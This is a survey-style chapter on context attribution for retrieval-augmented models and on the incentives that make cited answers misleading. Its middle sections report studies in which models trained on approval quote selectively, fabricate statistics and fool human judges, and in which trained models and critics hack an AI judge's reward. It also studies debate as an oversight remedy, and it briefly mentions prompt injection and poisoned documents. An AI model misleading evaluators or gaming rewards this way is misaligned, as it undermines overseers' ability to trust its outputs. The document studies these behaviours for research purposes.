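The number test that Abbas and colleagues ran can show that an answer depended on the retrieved passages, but not which ones. To find that out, researchers use a removal test, in which they delete parts of the text they gave the model and measure how much less likely the original answer becomes. The test doesn't rely on the model's own citations, so researchers can use it to check them.

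### Removing one passage at a time

The simplest version removes each passage in turn. If R is the answer and C is the full set of passages, the score of passage i is

score(i) = P(R | C) − P(R | C without i)

After a passage is removed, the model reads the remaining passages, the question and the original answer, and computes the probability of each word in that answer. It doesn't write a new answer. Testing m passages takes m + 1 runs, one with all the passages and one with each passage removed (*Jevidence*, 2026).

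The test fails when two passages state the same fact. Suppose the probabilities are as follows:

| Passages supplied | Probability of the answer |
|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 |
| A only | 0.94 |
| B only | 0.94 |
| Neither | 0.30 |

Removing passage A alone lowers the probability by 0.01, from 0.95 to 0.94, and so does removing passage B alone. Together the two passages raise it by 0.65, but a reader who saw only their individual scores might conclude that neither mattered.

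The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors, averages a passage's effect over all possible orders of removal:

A removed first: 0.95 − 0.94 = 0.01
A removed second: 0.94 − 0.30 = 0.64
Shapley value of A: (0.01 + 0.64) / 2 = 0.325

B also gets 0.325, and the two values add up to the full 0.65. But equal values don't show that the model used both passages. A model that took the fact from A, and used B only when A was missing, would produce the same four probabilities.

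Exact Shapley values require a run for every combination of passages, which means 32 runs for five passages and more than a million for twenty. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore considers them feasible only for small numbers of documents. *MaxShapley* (2025) avoids running every combination by having a language model rate how well each source supports each point in the answer, then computing each source's share of the credit from these ratings. These shares measure support, so a source that had no effect on the answer can still receive credit.

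Other researchers have tried to reduce the computation that single removal requires. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) studies how few model calls are enough to estimate all the single-removal scores, and *Jevidence* trains a method to predict them from the model's internal signals. Even perfect estimates would give A and B scores of 0.01 each.

Repeated facts are common in real documents. In *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026), about 20% of a test sample of questions about long documents needed a fact that also appeared outside the location listed as evidence. Among the questions about financial reports, 14 of 26 did. The researchers then took questions where the pages contained such a copy, masked the listed location, and asked four models again. Between 76% and 94% of the previously correct answers stayed correct. When they masked every copy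 they had found, only 20 to 53% did. For 41 to 56% of the answers, depending on the model, masking one location made no difference but masking all of them did. (These figures come from only 25 to 32 answers per model.)

Masking every copy of a fact tests whether the answer depended on it, but Yuan and colleagues stress that this can't identify which copy the model read. The test also requires finding every copy. Masking the copies found by their automatic search produced 78% of the additional effect of masking all the annotated copies.

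### ContextCite: learning from random deletions

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) deletes many sentences at once, in random combinations:

1. Split the supplied text into sentences and delete each one with a probability of 50%.
2. Compute the probability of the original answer given what remains.
3. Repeat this between 32 and 256 times.
4. Fit a formula that predicts the probability from the sentences present.

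The formula is

log( P / (1 − P) ) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if sentence i is present and 0 if it is not. The left side converts a probability, which must lie between 0 and 1, into a number of any size. The weight wᵢ is the sentence's score.

A text often has more sentences than there are deletions to learn from. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a method that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. This works if only a few sentences affect the answer, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found is often the case. For an answer about the weather in Antarctica, 32 random deletions were enough to single out two of 98 sentences.

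In the two-passage example, fitting the formula to all four combinations without the penalty gives A and B a weight of about 1.9 each, so neither weight drops to zero. But a sum of weights can't represent the fact that the second copy adds almost nothing. The fitted formula predicts a probability of 50% with neither passage, but the true value is 30%.

A passage also scores lower when other passages repeat its fact. When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on documents with repeated facts, the listed passage scored about a third as high as such a passage did without copies. Its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0, so a display of the top three sources would often have left it out.

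Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two small models, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, which answered questions and summarised news. They deleted the highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's probability fell. They also made new random deletions and checked whether the scores ranked the effects correctly. With only 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat removing one sentence at a time, text similarity and two methods that use the model's internal signals.

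Both measures reward a method for predicting the effects of removal. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, point out that this favours methods that work by removal. In their tests with Llama 3 8B on one question-answering dataset, ContextCite, which works by removal, scored 0.97 out of 1 on the ranking measure, while TokenShapley, which relies on the model's internal representations, scored 0.39. The gap shows that ContextCite predicts the effects of removal well, but not that removal is the best measure of what a model used.

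A test provides better evidence when the cause of the answer is known. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on prompt injection attacks, in which instructions hidden in the supplied text take over the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden instructions as the most influential source more than 95% of the time.

ContextCite can also identify a passage that the model misread, even though that passage doesn't support the answer. A support check would show only that the answer lacked evidence, not which passage led to the mistake.

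### SelfCite: rewarding necessary and sufficient citations

A passage can be enough to produce an answer without being needed for it. Trinh and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B six segments of text per question and ranked them with TracLLM, another removal method. The top segment alone preserved 86% of the accuracy gain from the full text, but removing it reduced that gain by only 25%, presumably because other segments contained the same information.

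Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, reward citations for having both properties. For a statement R and a set of cited sentences E, they compute

necessity = log P(R | C) − log P(R | C without E)
sufficiency = log P(R | E) − log P(R | C)

Adding the two cancels log P(R | C) and leaves

reward = log P(R | E) − log P(R | C without E)

In the two-passage example, citing A alone gives a reward of log 0.94 − log 0.94 = 0. Citing both gives log 0.95 − log 0.30 ≈ 1.15, so the reward is higher when both copies are shown. But the formula has no penalty for citing irrelevant passages. Adding a third passage that changes none of the probabilities leaves the reward at 1.15.

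Chuang and colleagues trained a model to prefer citations with higher rewards, which tended to be slightly longer. The model learned to pad its citations, and its citation score on HotpotQA fell from 64.1 to 60.5. The score rose to 71.5 when they added random nearby sentences to the shorter, rejected citations so that length no longer distinguished good examples from bad ones.

The main experiments started from LongCite-8B, a model already trained to cite individual sentences. In one method, the researchers sampled ten possible citations for each statement and kept the one with the highest reward, without training the model further. In another, they trained the model on about 2,000 examples of such choices. The table shows average scores over five tasks from the LongBench-Cite benchmark.

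| Method | Citation score |
|---|---|
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| Choosing the best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| Training on the reward | 77.9 |
| Training, then choosing the best of ten | 79.1 |
| ContextCite with 32 deletions | 64.3 |
| ContextCite with 256 deletions | 68.9 |

The ContextCite results use a different model, so the comparison isn't exact. In all cases, GPT-4o judged whether the cited sentences were relevant and whether they supported each statement. Because the reward measures dependence but the benchmark measures support, the gains show that the citations became more useful for checking answers, but not how much more faithful they became.

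### Reading dependence from inside the model

Some methods examine the model's internal calculations instead of repeatedly deleting text. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such method, MIRAGE. It compares the model's predictions for each word of the answer with and without the documents, and selects the words where the predictions change most. For each selected word, it uses gradients to find which words in the documents pushed the model towards that word and away from the one it would have chosen without the documents. MIRAGE then cites the documents that contain those words.

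MIRAGE agreed with human judgements in 83% of cases on questions in five languages, and in 87% after the researchers tuned its threshold on 142 labelled examples. A support checker with machine translation reached 84%. But the human annotators judged whether each document supported the answer, so agreement with them doesn't establish faithfulness.

In one example from the study, Zephyr, a model with seven billion parameters, wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms. The document it cited says only that the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm. A support checker wrongly accepted the citation, while MIRAGE cited nothing, which Qi and colleagues count as a success. But Zephyr may have misread the document, in which case the document influenced the answer and a faithful method should have cited it. Removing the document and measuring the effect on the answer would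 have helped settle this.

Attention weights are another internal signal. They determine how strongly each attention head draws on each earlier word. Averaging them over all heads worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini. The heads have different functions. When a model answered a question about a football player's shortest field goal, one head gave the most weight to the distances of his three field goals, while others gave the most weight to apparently unrelated words.

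In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) therefore developed AT2, which learns how much to rely on each attention head. They made 32 random deletions for each of 2,000 training examples and adjusted the heads' weights until the combined attention predicted the deletions' effects. AT2 performed about as well as fitting a new formula for every answer. Because it learns to predict the effects of deletions, it may miss the same dependencies that deletions miss.

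The methods differ widely in cost. A run here means one pass of the model over the text.

| Method | Cost for each answer | Access required |
|---|---|---|
| Single removal | One run per source, plus one | Probabilities of the answer's words |
| Exact Shapley values | 2ⁿ runs for n sources | Same |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 runs | Same |
| SelfCite, best of ten | Two runs per distinct citation, about ten per statement | Same |
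| SelfCite, after training | No extra runs | A model trained this way |
| MIRAGE | Two runs, plus a gradient calculation for each selected word | The model's weights |
| AT2 | Less than half a run, after about 64,000 for training | The model's attention weights |
| Masking all copies | A new answer for each fact, plus a search for copies | Only the model's answers |

Abbas and colleagues would need a model's probabilities with and without the retrieved text, but they note that closed frontier models do not expose these. Outsiders can still mask text and ask the model again, as Yuan and colleagues did with GPT-6.1 Sol.

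### Good answers with part of the evidence missing

A correct answer can still cite too little evidence. *Citation Failure in LLMs* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) gives the example of a question about when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document states that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model that gives this date but cites only the second document omits the evidence that Kinshasa is the capital.

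They tested 18 models on questions with known answers and known evidence, and analyzed the citations for correct answers separately. When one document was enough to answer the question, models with at least three billion parameters nearly always cited it. On MuSiQue, where each answer depends on a chain of two to four facts, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the required documents and Llama-3.1-8B cited 54%. Models usually cited the document that contained the final answer more reliably than the documents earlier in the chain.

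This benchmark requires a model to cite a document even if it already knows the fact. A model that knew the Congolese capital from training might not have used the document about Kinshasa, and not citing it would then be faithful but unhelpful. Memory is less likely to explain missing citations on NeoQA, which asks about invented news events. GPT-5.2 cited 94% of the required documents on NeoQA, and Llama-3.3-70B cited 61%. The questions are multiple-choice, so some correct answers may still have been guesses.

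Attention could recover some of the missing citations. On two further datasets with longer answers, attention-based methods improved on the models' own citations by at least 10% on average. They worked best for documents that contained the answer's wording and less well for documents that supplied earlier steps toward the answer. A text search using both the question and the answer was better at finding the latter.

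Buchmann and Gurevych combined the models' own citations, attention and text search into one score, which improved results by at least 5% on average for each of six models. However, text search finds documents that look relevant whether or not the model used them, so the combined score no longer measures only which sources the answer depended on.

### Knowledge from training and documents never fetched

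What a model learned in training can act like passage B in the example, except that nobody can delete it. If the answer has a probability of 0.95 with the passages and 0.94 without any of them, every removal method gives the passages almost no credit, even though the model may have taken the answer from them this time.

Trinh and colleagues tested this by training three models on cybersecurity documents and comparing source rankings before and after. Agreement for four methods was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means full agreement and the top ranks count most. For the three methods that use the answer's probability, including ContextCite, scores generally fell after training.

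They consider this a failure because a passage that supports the correct answer still supports it after the model has learned the fact. But if the score is meant to measure dependence, a lower score can be accurate, since the model depends on the passage less. The lower score becomes misleading when a user concludes from it that the passage is irrelevant, or when a system discards the passage because of it.

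Trinh and colleagues also adapted the methods to classify each segment as coming from the training documents or from new ones. None did much better than guessing, and the best result was 52%. However, the labels recorded where the text came from, not whether the model had used its memory for that answer.

Abbas and colleagues used their number test to label the answers, then compared how well ten methods separated claims based on the passages from claims made from memory. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random claim from memory as more suspicious than a random claim from the passages, so guessing scores 0.5. Single removal averaged 0.61 across six models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they ran it on. The best methods reached 0.79 by comparing the model's predictions at the disputed number with and without the passages.

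Abbas and colleagues say deletion gave weak results because it only removes support for an answer, whereas a false number in a passage forces the model to use either the passage or its memory. Even the best methods mainly detected which claims the model could produce from memory. The score for one of these methods fell from 0.78 to 0.65 when the researchers looked only at claims that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could produce without any passages. No more than 45% of the warnings were correct on any of the six models, so most warnings would have been about sound citations.

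In the speed-camera example, where eight of the ten reports found no change, a removal test could correctly confirm that one of the two favourable reports produced the answer. The other eight might receive negative scores, because removing them would make the answer more likely, but a list of the most influential sources would leave them out. Documents that the search never returned, or that an agent never opened, can't receive a score, so if the search had returned only the two favourable reports, even the full list of scores would omit the other eight.

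## A model trained for approval that quotes selectively

Developers often train language models on human ratings. If raters judge an answer by the evidence shown with it, training favours evidence that raters find convincing, whether or not it fairly represents what the model left out. Two of the first teams to train models to cite sources pointed this out in their papers.

### Early warnings from WebGPT and GopherCite

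OpenAI's WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that searched the web and collected references, which human raters used to judge its answers. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) chose this procedure in *WebGPT* because checking whether a few sources support a claim is much easier than checking whether the claim is true, and raters agree more often. But they warned that it rewards a model for cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing, even if those references don't fairly reflect the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which usually accepted the assumptions built into a question. They expected the problem to grow with more capable models and more subjective questions.

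DeepMind's GopherCite made quotes easier to check. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, constrained the model so that anything it presented as a quote had to match its source word for word. Raters marked whether the quote was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true, and which of two answers they preferred. A reward model, a second model that predicts human ratings, learned from these judgements. To answer a question, GopherCite then

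1. fetched the top results of a Google search,
2. wrote up to 64 candidate answers, each drawing on one search result and quoting from it, and
3. displayed the candidate with the highest predicted rating.

In one version of the speed-camera example, two of the ten reports found fewer crashes and eight found no change. One candidate could say that cameras reduce crashes and another that they make no difference, each with an equally clear supporting quote. The reward model scores each candidate separately, so it can't take into account how many reports are on each side. A balanced answer would need several quotes, but GopherCite could give only one.

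Raters judged 80% of GopherCite's answers to factual questions to be reasonable replies that the quote supported. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, 59% of the answers met this standard but only 22% were true. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Menick and colleagues partly blame the requirement to quote a source. No web page says that Red Bull doesn't make people grow wings, so the model would have nothing to quote in support of a true answer.

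"Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes" concludes that exact quotes do not rule out cherry-picking. For example, a study can seem convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it. The researchers also made no attempt to ensure that a quote reflected why the model gave its answer. GopherCite wrote the answer first and then chose a quote to go with it.

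### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether training for approval makes wrong answers harder to catch. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their ratings, and the language model learns to write outputs that the reward model scores highly.

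The main task used QuALITY, a set of reading comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens. Each question came with the correct answer and the most tempting wrong one. Llama-2-7B, a small open-weight model, had to pick one of the two answers and argue for it. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models. One had learned from people's ratings of similar arguments, and the other from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models.

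The researchers then hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, to judge the answers to 250 questions. The judges could read the passage but had only three minutes to decide. They earned $3 for a correct judgement and $1.50 for a wrong one, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| | Reward model based on ratings of arguments | Reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes |
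|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy | Hardly changed | Hardly changed |
| Answers the judges approved | Up 6.0 points | Up 9.4 points |
| Judges' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% |

The last row covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the first reward model, the judges did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, so they had not become less careful. Error rates rose for more than 70% of the judges, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. In a programming version of the experiment, acceptance of wrong programs rose similarly, from 29.6% to 47.9%.

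As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the model on whether its answers were correct. Its accuracy improved, and the judges' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than it had after training for approval. This suggests that the approval-based reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused most of the effect.

The model invented evidence and quoted selectively both before and after training, but it did so more convincingly afterwards. One question asked whether the Belphins, who govern Earth in a science-fiction story, are robots or aliens. They are robots, but both versions chose aliens. The untrained version quoted a character who says that everybody is happy, and a judge objected that this didn't support the answer. The trained version quoted a line that mentions the stars, and a judge wrote that it "provides the evidence needed". In another case, the trained model defended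 a wrong answer about open-access publishing with statistics that Wen and colleagues describe as fabricated, and the judge gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing.

Wen and colleagues did not count how often the model used each tactic. After training, its arguments were also more consistent and their logical errors harder to spot, so we don't know how much of the increase came from selective quotation.

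### Missing stories and the question of intent

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found two serious problems in the code behind these results. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The language model received only roughly the first 482 tokens of each story, about a tenth of the average length. GPT-4o judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The language model therefore had little chance of finding the right answer, and the reward model could not determine whether its answer was right. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the language model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

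They then gave both models the full stories, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 and let it reason before answering. Training with the Chatbot Arena reward now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They conclude that the original study probably overstated the effect, but accept that training for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

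The lead researcher of the original study told Chandna and colleagues that withholding the story was deliberate, because the judges in earlier debate experiments hadn't seen it either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other information to judge by.

Their critique is also incomplete, because they reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human judges. Nobody has measured how convincing the corrected model is in the 28% of cases where it is still wrong. The original judgements remain valid for the models people saw, whose wrong answers did fool readers who had the whole passage.

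The faulty set-up shows what a model can learn when its reward depends only on the evidence it displays. When the source is a single story, developers can avoid this by giving the reward model the full text. With a search assistant, the rater would also have to look at every page the assistant read but did not cite.

The experiment provides much less evidence about the model's intent. When Wen and colleagues call the misleading behaviour unintended, they mean that the developers did not intend it. The results fit what Shi and colleagues call behavioural deception, a side effect of training. The shortened stories make a strategic explanation harder to support, because a model given only a tenth of a story would often have lacked the information to detect that its answer was wrong.

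Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong outputs from the model's internal signals. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but theirs did little better than guessing on the RLHF model. The model may not have represented internally that its outputs were wrong, or the detector may have relied on the wrong signal.

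Newer models can also learn to exploit a judge, even when neither side lacks information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on mathematics problems. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each problem and solution and supplied the reward. The trained model's accuracy rose at first, then fell while its reward kept rising. The judge was an AI model and the task involved no sources, so the result supports the general point about incentives but doesn't test selective quotation.

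### How readers respond to citations

If people reward citations without checking them, training on their ratings will encourage models to add citations that look good. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested whether people reward citations this way. Each of 303 participants asked a chatbot ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. ChatGPT wrote the answers, and each came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw links that a search had found for that answer, while others saw links taken at random from other people's questions.

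Participants trusted answers with citations more, even when the links were random, though relevant links raised trust more than random ones. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked the links for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or just under 10%, even though hovering over a link to see its address counted as a check. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, perhaps because what they saw lowered their trust or because they checked answers they already doubted.

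Even the relevant links were not faithful, because the researchers searched for them after ChatGPT had written its answer. They increased trust anyway.

Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied the same question outside the laboratory in *Search Arena*. Their site, part of Chatbot Arena, showed users answers from two anonymous search assistants and let them vote for the better one. Users cast more than 12,000 votes in seven weeks, and answers with more citations tended to win.

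Miroyan and colleagues tested whether the content of cited pages mattered to users. They had a language model check the citations in about 800 conversations, then estimated how strongly each type of citation was associated with winning votes. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so users favoured both almost equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

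These are correlations, and users may have preferred answers with many irrelevant citations for other reasons. Some of the "irrelevant" pages were near misses, where the model had inferred slightly more than was in the source, which users could easily overlook. Still, Wen and colleagues used votes from the same site to build one of their reward models. A reward model trained on the Search Arena votes could learn to reward citations whether or not they support the claim.

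Both studies looked at whether the sources supported the answers. Neither told readers what else the search had found, so they don't show whether people would notice or mind if an assistant left out contrary sources.

### An opponent who looks for evidence against the claim

Nakano and colleagues and Menick and colleagues both suggested remedying this by having a model look for evidence against the claim. If a study failed to replicate, this opposing model could quote the failed replications. The idea comes from debate, a method Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner.

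*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) compared debate with a single adviser, using QuALITY stories that the judges were not allowed to read. In a debate, two copies of GPT-4 Turbo read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. With a single adviser, one copy argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, which was wrong half the time. Both formats had the same 900-word limit. In both, a program marked every quote that matched the story exactly, and judges were told to trust only those.

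| Judge | No help | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

This comparison comes close to a direct test of Menick and colleagues' warning. The single adviser's quotes were verified too, yet people chose the wrong answer 22% of the time. With an opponent, that fell to 12%. Khan and colleagues read the transcripts of the mistakes. With a single adviser, people most often went wrong because they failed to get an adviser defending the wrong answer to reveal key quotes. In debates, they most often went wrong because the debater defending the right answer argued weakly, usually because it had chosen poor quotes.

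*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a similar finding from an earlier experiment by Michael and colleagues with human advisers. Many of the judges' errors arose because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model rated most convincing. Greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate when two models debated, because it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate when a single model advised them. GopherCite chose its answers in much the same way, with no opposing model to argue against them.

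### Later results and objections

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19, a subject on which many people already had firm views. GPT-4o argued from reference sources and cited them. Debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with a single adviser barely changed, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. That small average change combined large effects in opposite directions. The adviser corrected 75% of initially wrong judgements when it argued for the truth, but turned 51% of initially correct judgements wrong when it argued against the truth.

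The most recent large experiment used stronger debaters and dropped the hidden story. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, had Claude Opus 4.5 argue about little-known scientific and technological developments. Debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser again made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance.

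Some researchers object that these experiments handicap the single adviser. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) points out that an adviser assigned an answer may have to defend one it would not endorse. A fairer comparison would let the adviser choose. If it is usually right, people who believe it will usually be right too, and an opponent has less to add. The paper also notes that debate has had a smaller advantage in subjects such as mathematics and coding than in experiments with hidden passages. However, assigning answers shows what happens when an adviser is wrong, which is the case that matters for selective quotation.

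Part of the benefit may come simply from seeing both sides. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a study in which judges read separate arguments for each answer, without rebuttals. This worked better than the other alternatives to debate in the study.

The opponent may also learn to mislead. Kenton and colleagues trained their mathematics model to write solutions and to criticise them, and rewarded the critic more when the judge rejected the solution. This kept the judge reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and did not fall afterwards. In early runs, however, the critic's comments grew longer until it won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long criticisms. The researchers had to limit criticisms to 150 words, which also kept the critic from fully explaining real errors.

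Evidence on both sides of a question creates a further difficulty. In a QuALITY story, one passage can settle the question, so an opponent who finds it can expose a wrong answer. Khan and colleagues leave open whether debate would work as well for scientific questions, where the debaters would have to quote from a large literature.

The earlier example of ten results shows why it might not. A single sender who shows two favourable results leaves a sceptical reader with an error rate of about 43%. Suppose an opponent may now show two unfavourable results. Whether the claim is true or false, there is an 85% chance that both sides can find two, and the reader is then back at 50%. In the other 15% of cases one side comes up short, which almost always reveals the truth. The overall error rate is

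0.85 × 0.5 ≈ 43%,

so the opponent has not helped at all. If the debaters could continue until they had shown all ten results, the error rate would fall to 10%. An opponent could also try to get there faster by saying that eight of the ten results were unfavourable, but a tool that verifies individual quotes could not confirm the count.

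## Research agents that choose which documents to read and cite

A research agent is a language model that finds its own evidence, unlike the models in the debate experiments, which argued from a story or sources that researchers had given them. It runs searches, decides which pages to open and when it has read enough, and then writes a report with citations. Several companies sell such agents as "deep research". Even if every citation in a report is accurate, the cited documents as a group can favour one side, partly because what the agent finds early affects what it looks for later.

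### How early finds steer the search

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle that research agents share. The agent splits the request into smaller tasks, gathers material for each, writes a draft and has a reviewing model criticise it. The reviewer often sees only the material the writer used, so it can catch a contradiction in the draft but not a study the search missed.

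Agents also differ in how much they read. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities*, Sharma and Suchdev (2026) recorded 36 runs in which agents compared two companies. The agent using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-terra opened official documents and searched within them. The agent using Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 could open pages too, but wrote all 18 of its reports from search results alone.

Suppose an agent investigates whether speed cameras reduce crashes. It opens a favourable study from one city, searches for studies of the same programme in other cities, finds two more favourable ones and stops. It may summarise all three correctly, but it never looked for places where cameras made no difference.

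Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, observed this kind of drift in a public research agent. They ran the agent twice on each question with the same collection of documents. One run ranked supporting documents first, and the other ranked opposing documents first. Both runs began with the same query and used the same random draws, and the model always gave the same response to the same input, so later queries could differ only because the agent had read different documents. By the fourth search, the queries differed in 63.9% of the pairs.

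A poor start can also keep an agent from finding the right answer. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified failed runs by the first mistake the agent did not recover from. About 78% of failures began in early exploration on BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, compared with about 6% on GAIA, where the next step is usually clearer. Agents that investigated specific candidates but rarely changed direction succeeded on only 25% of the BrowseComp questions.

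Zhou and colleagues address this by starting up to five separate searches, each with its own hypothesis, and comparing their evidence at the end. This raised the accuracy of one model, Qwen3.5-122B, from 46.7% to 60.0% on a subset of BrowseComp. Running five ordinary searches and keeping the most confident answer reached 58.3%, so most of the gain may come from searching several times. These results don't measure whether the evidence shown is balanced, because each BrowseComp question has one right answer.

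A single document can mislead an agent. *DRNOISE* (2026) keeps the question, the truthful records and the search tool the same, and adds one plausible document that directly states a wrong answer. An agent that accepts that document can return a confident, well-cited but wrong conclusion, even though the records that would correct it are still available.

### The DeepTRACE audit

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, September 2025), the broadest audit of commercial products, tested nine search assistants and research agents on 303 questions. Of the questions, 168 came from ProCon, a website that presents both sides of public debates. Their wording could favour one side, as in "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?"

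A language model split each answer into statements and labelled those on debate questions as for, against or neutral. It then helped fill in two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid records which sources a statement cites, and the other records which sources support it. The audit has eight measures:

- One-sided answers: the share of answers to debate questions that lack either statements for or statements against.
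- Overconfident answers: the share that are one-sided and also have the most confident tone on a five-point scale.
- Relevant statements: the share of statements that help to answer the question.
- Uncited sources: the share of listed sources that no statement cites.
- Unsupported statements: the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports.
- Source necessity: the share of listed sources needed to cover all the supported statements.
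- Citation accuracy: the share of citations whose source supports the statement.
- Citation thoroughness: the share of all supporting pairs of statement and source that the answer cites.

Suppose an answer has seven citations, four of them accurate, and could have made ten accurate citations to its sources. Its citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. The table shows the results for the five deep research products.

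| | GPT-5 | YouChat | Perplexity | Copilot | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | 54.7% | 63.1% | 63.1% | 94.8% | 80.1% |
| Overconfident answers | 15.2% | 19.6% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| Relevant statements | 87.5% | 45.5% | 22.5% | 13.2% | 12.4% |
| Uncited sources | 0.0% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 32.6% | 14.5% |
| Unsupported statements | 12.5% | 74.6% | 97.5% | 90.2% | 53.6% |
| Source necessity | 87.5% | 63.2% | 5.5% | 31.2% | 33.1% |
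| Citation accuracy | 79.1% | 72.3% | 58.0% | 62.1% | 50.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | 87.5% | 83.5% | 9.1% | 13.2% | 27.1% |

GPT-5's deep research mode had by far the best-supported statements, but more than half of its answers to debate questions were one-sided. GPT-5's ordinary web search did worse, with 69.7% of its answers one-sided.

The test for one-sidedness is crude, because a single opposing statement was enough to pass and GPT-5's research reports averaged 142 statements. A one-sided answer can also be correct if nearly all the evidence supports one side, and the audit did not examine what each product had found but left out. Stronger evidence comes from one debate that Narayanan Venkit and colleagues asked about twice, wording the question to favour first one side and then the other. GPT-5 gave a one-sided answer that agreed with the question each time, so at least one of the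 answers must have misrepresented the evidence.

The figures for unsupported statements need caution too. They cover only relevant statements, which for Perplexity means about seven of the 30 in a typical report. Since 58% of Perplexity's citations were accurate, nearly all of its accurate citations must have belonged to statements that the judging model considered irrelevant. That model's decisions about support also agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, with a correlation of 0.62. (GPT-5 scored exactly 87.5% on three measures and 12.5% on a fourth, an odd coincidence that the paper does not discuss.)

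### Newer audits and the wider literature

The DeepTRACE results describe these products as they were on 27 August 2025. Sharma and Suchdev studied newer models in November 2026 and found that two well-cited reports can also disagree because each agent chooses its own criterion, which determines what evidence matters. They asked agents from OpenAI and Anthropic to compare Microsoft and Alphabet, in some runs with special attention to long-term growth. In the growth reports that ranked the companies, the OpenAI agent weighed growth against risk and favoured Microsoft, while the Anthropic agent judged growth by its speed and favoured Alphabet. The study is small, with six runs per agent for each prompt and one pair of companies.

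A citation can be accurate even when the cited study is outdated, disputed or unrepresentative. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) therefore checked claims from research reports against the wider scientific literature. Of the claims in their test set without planted errors, 27.0% lacked support.

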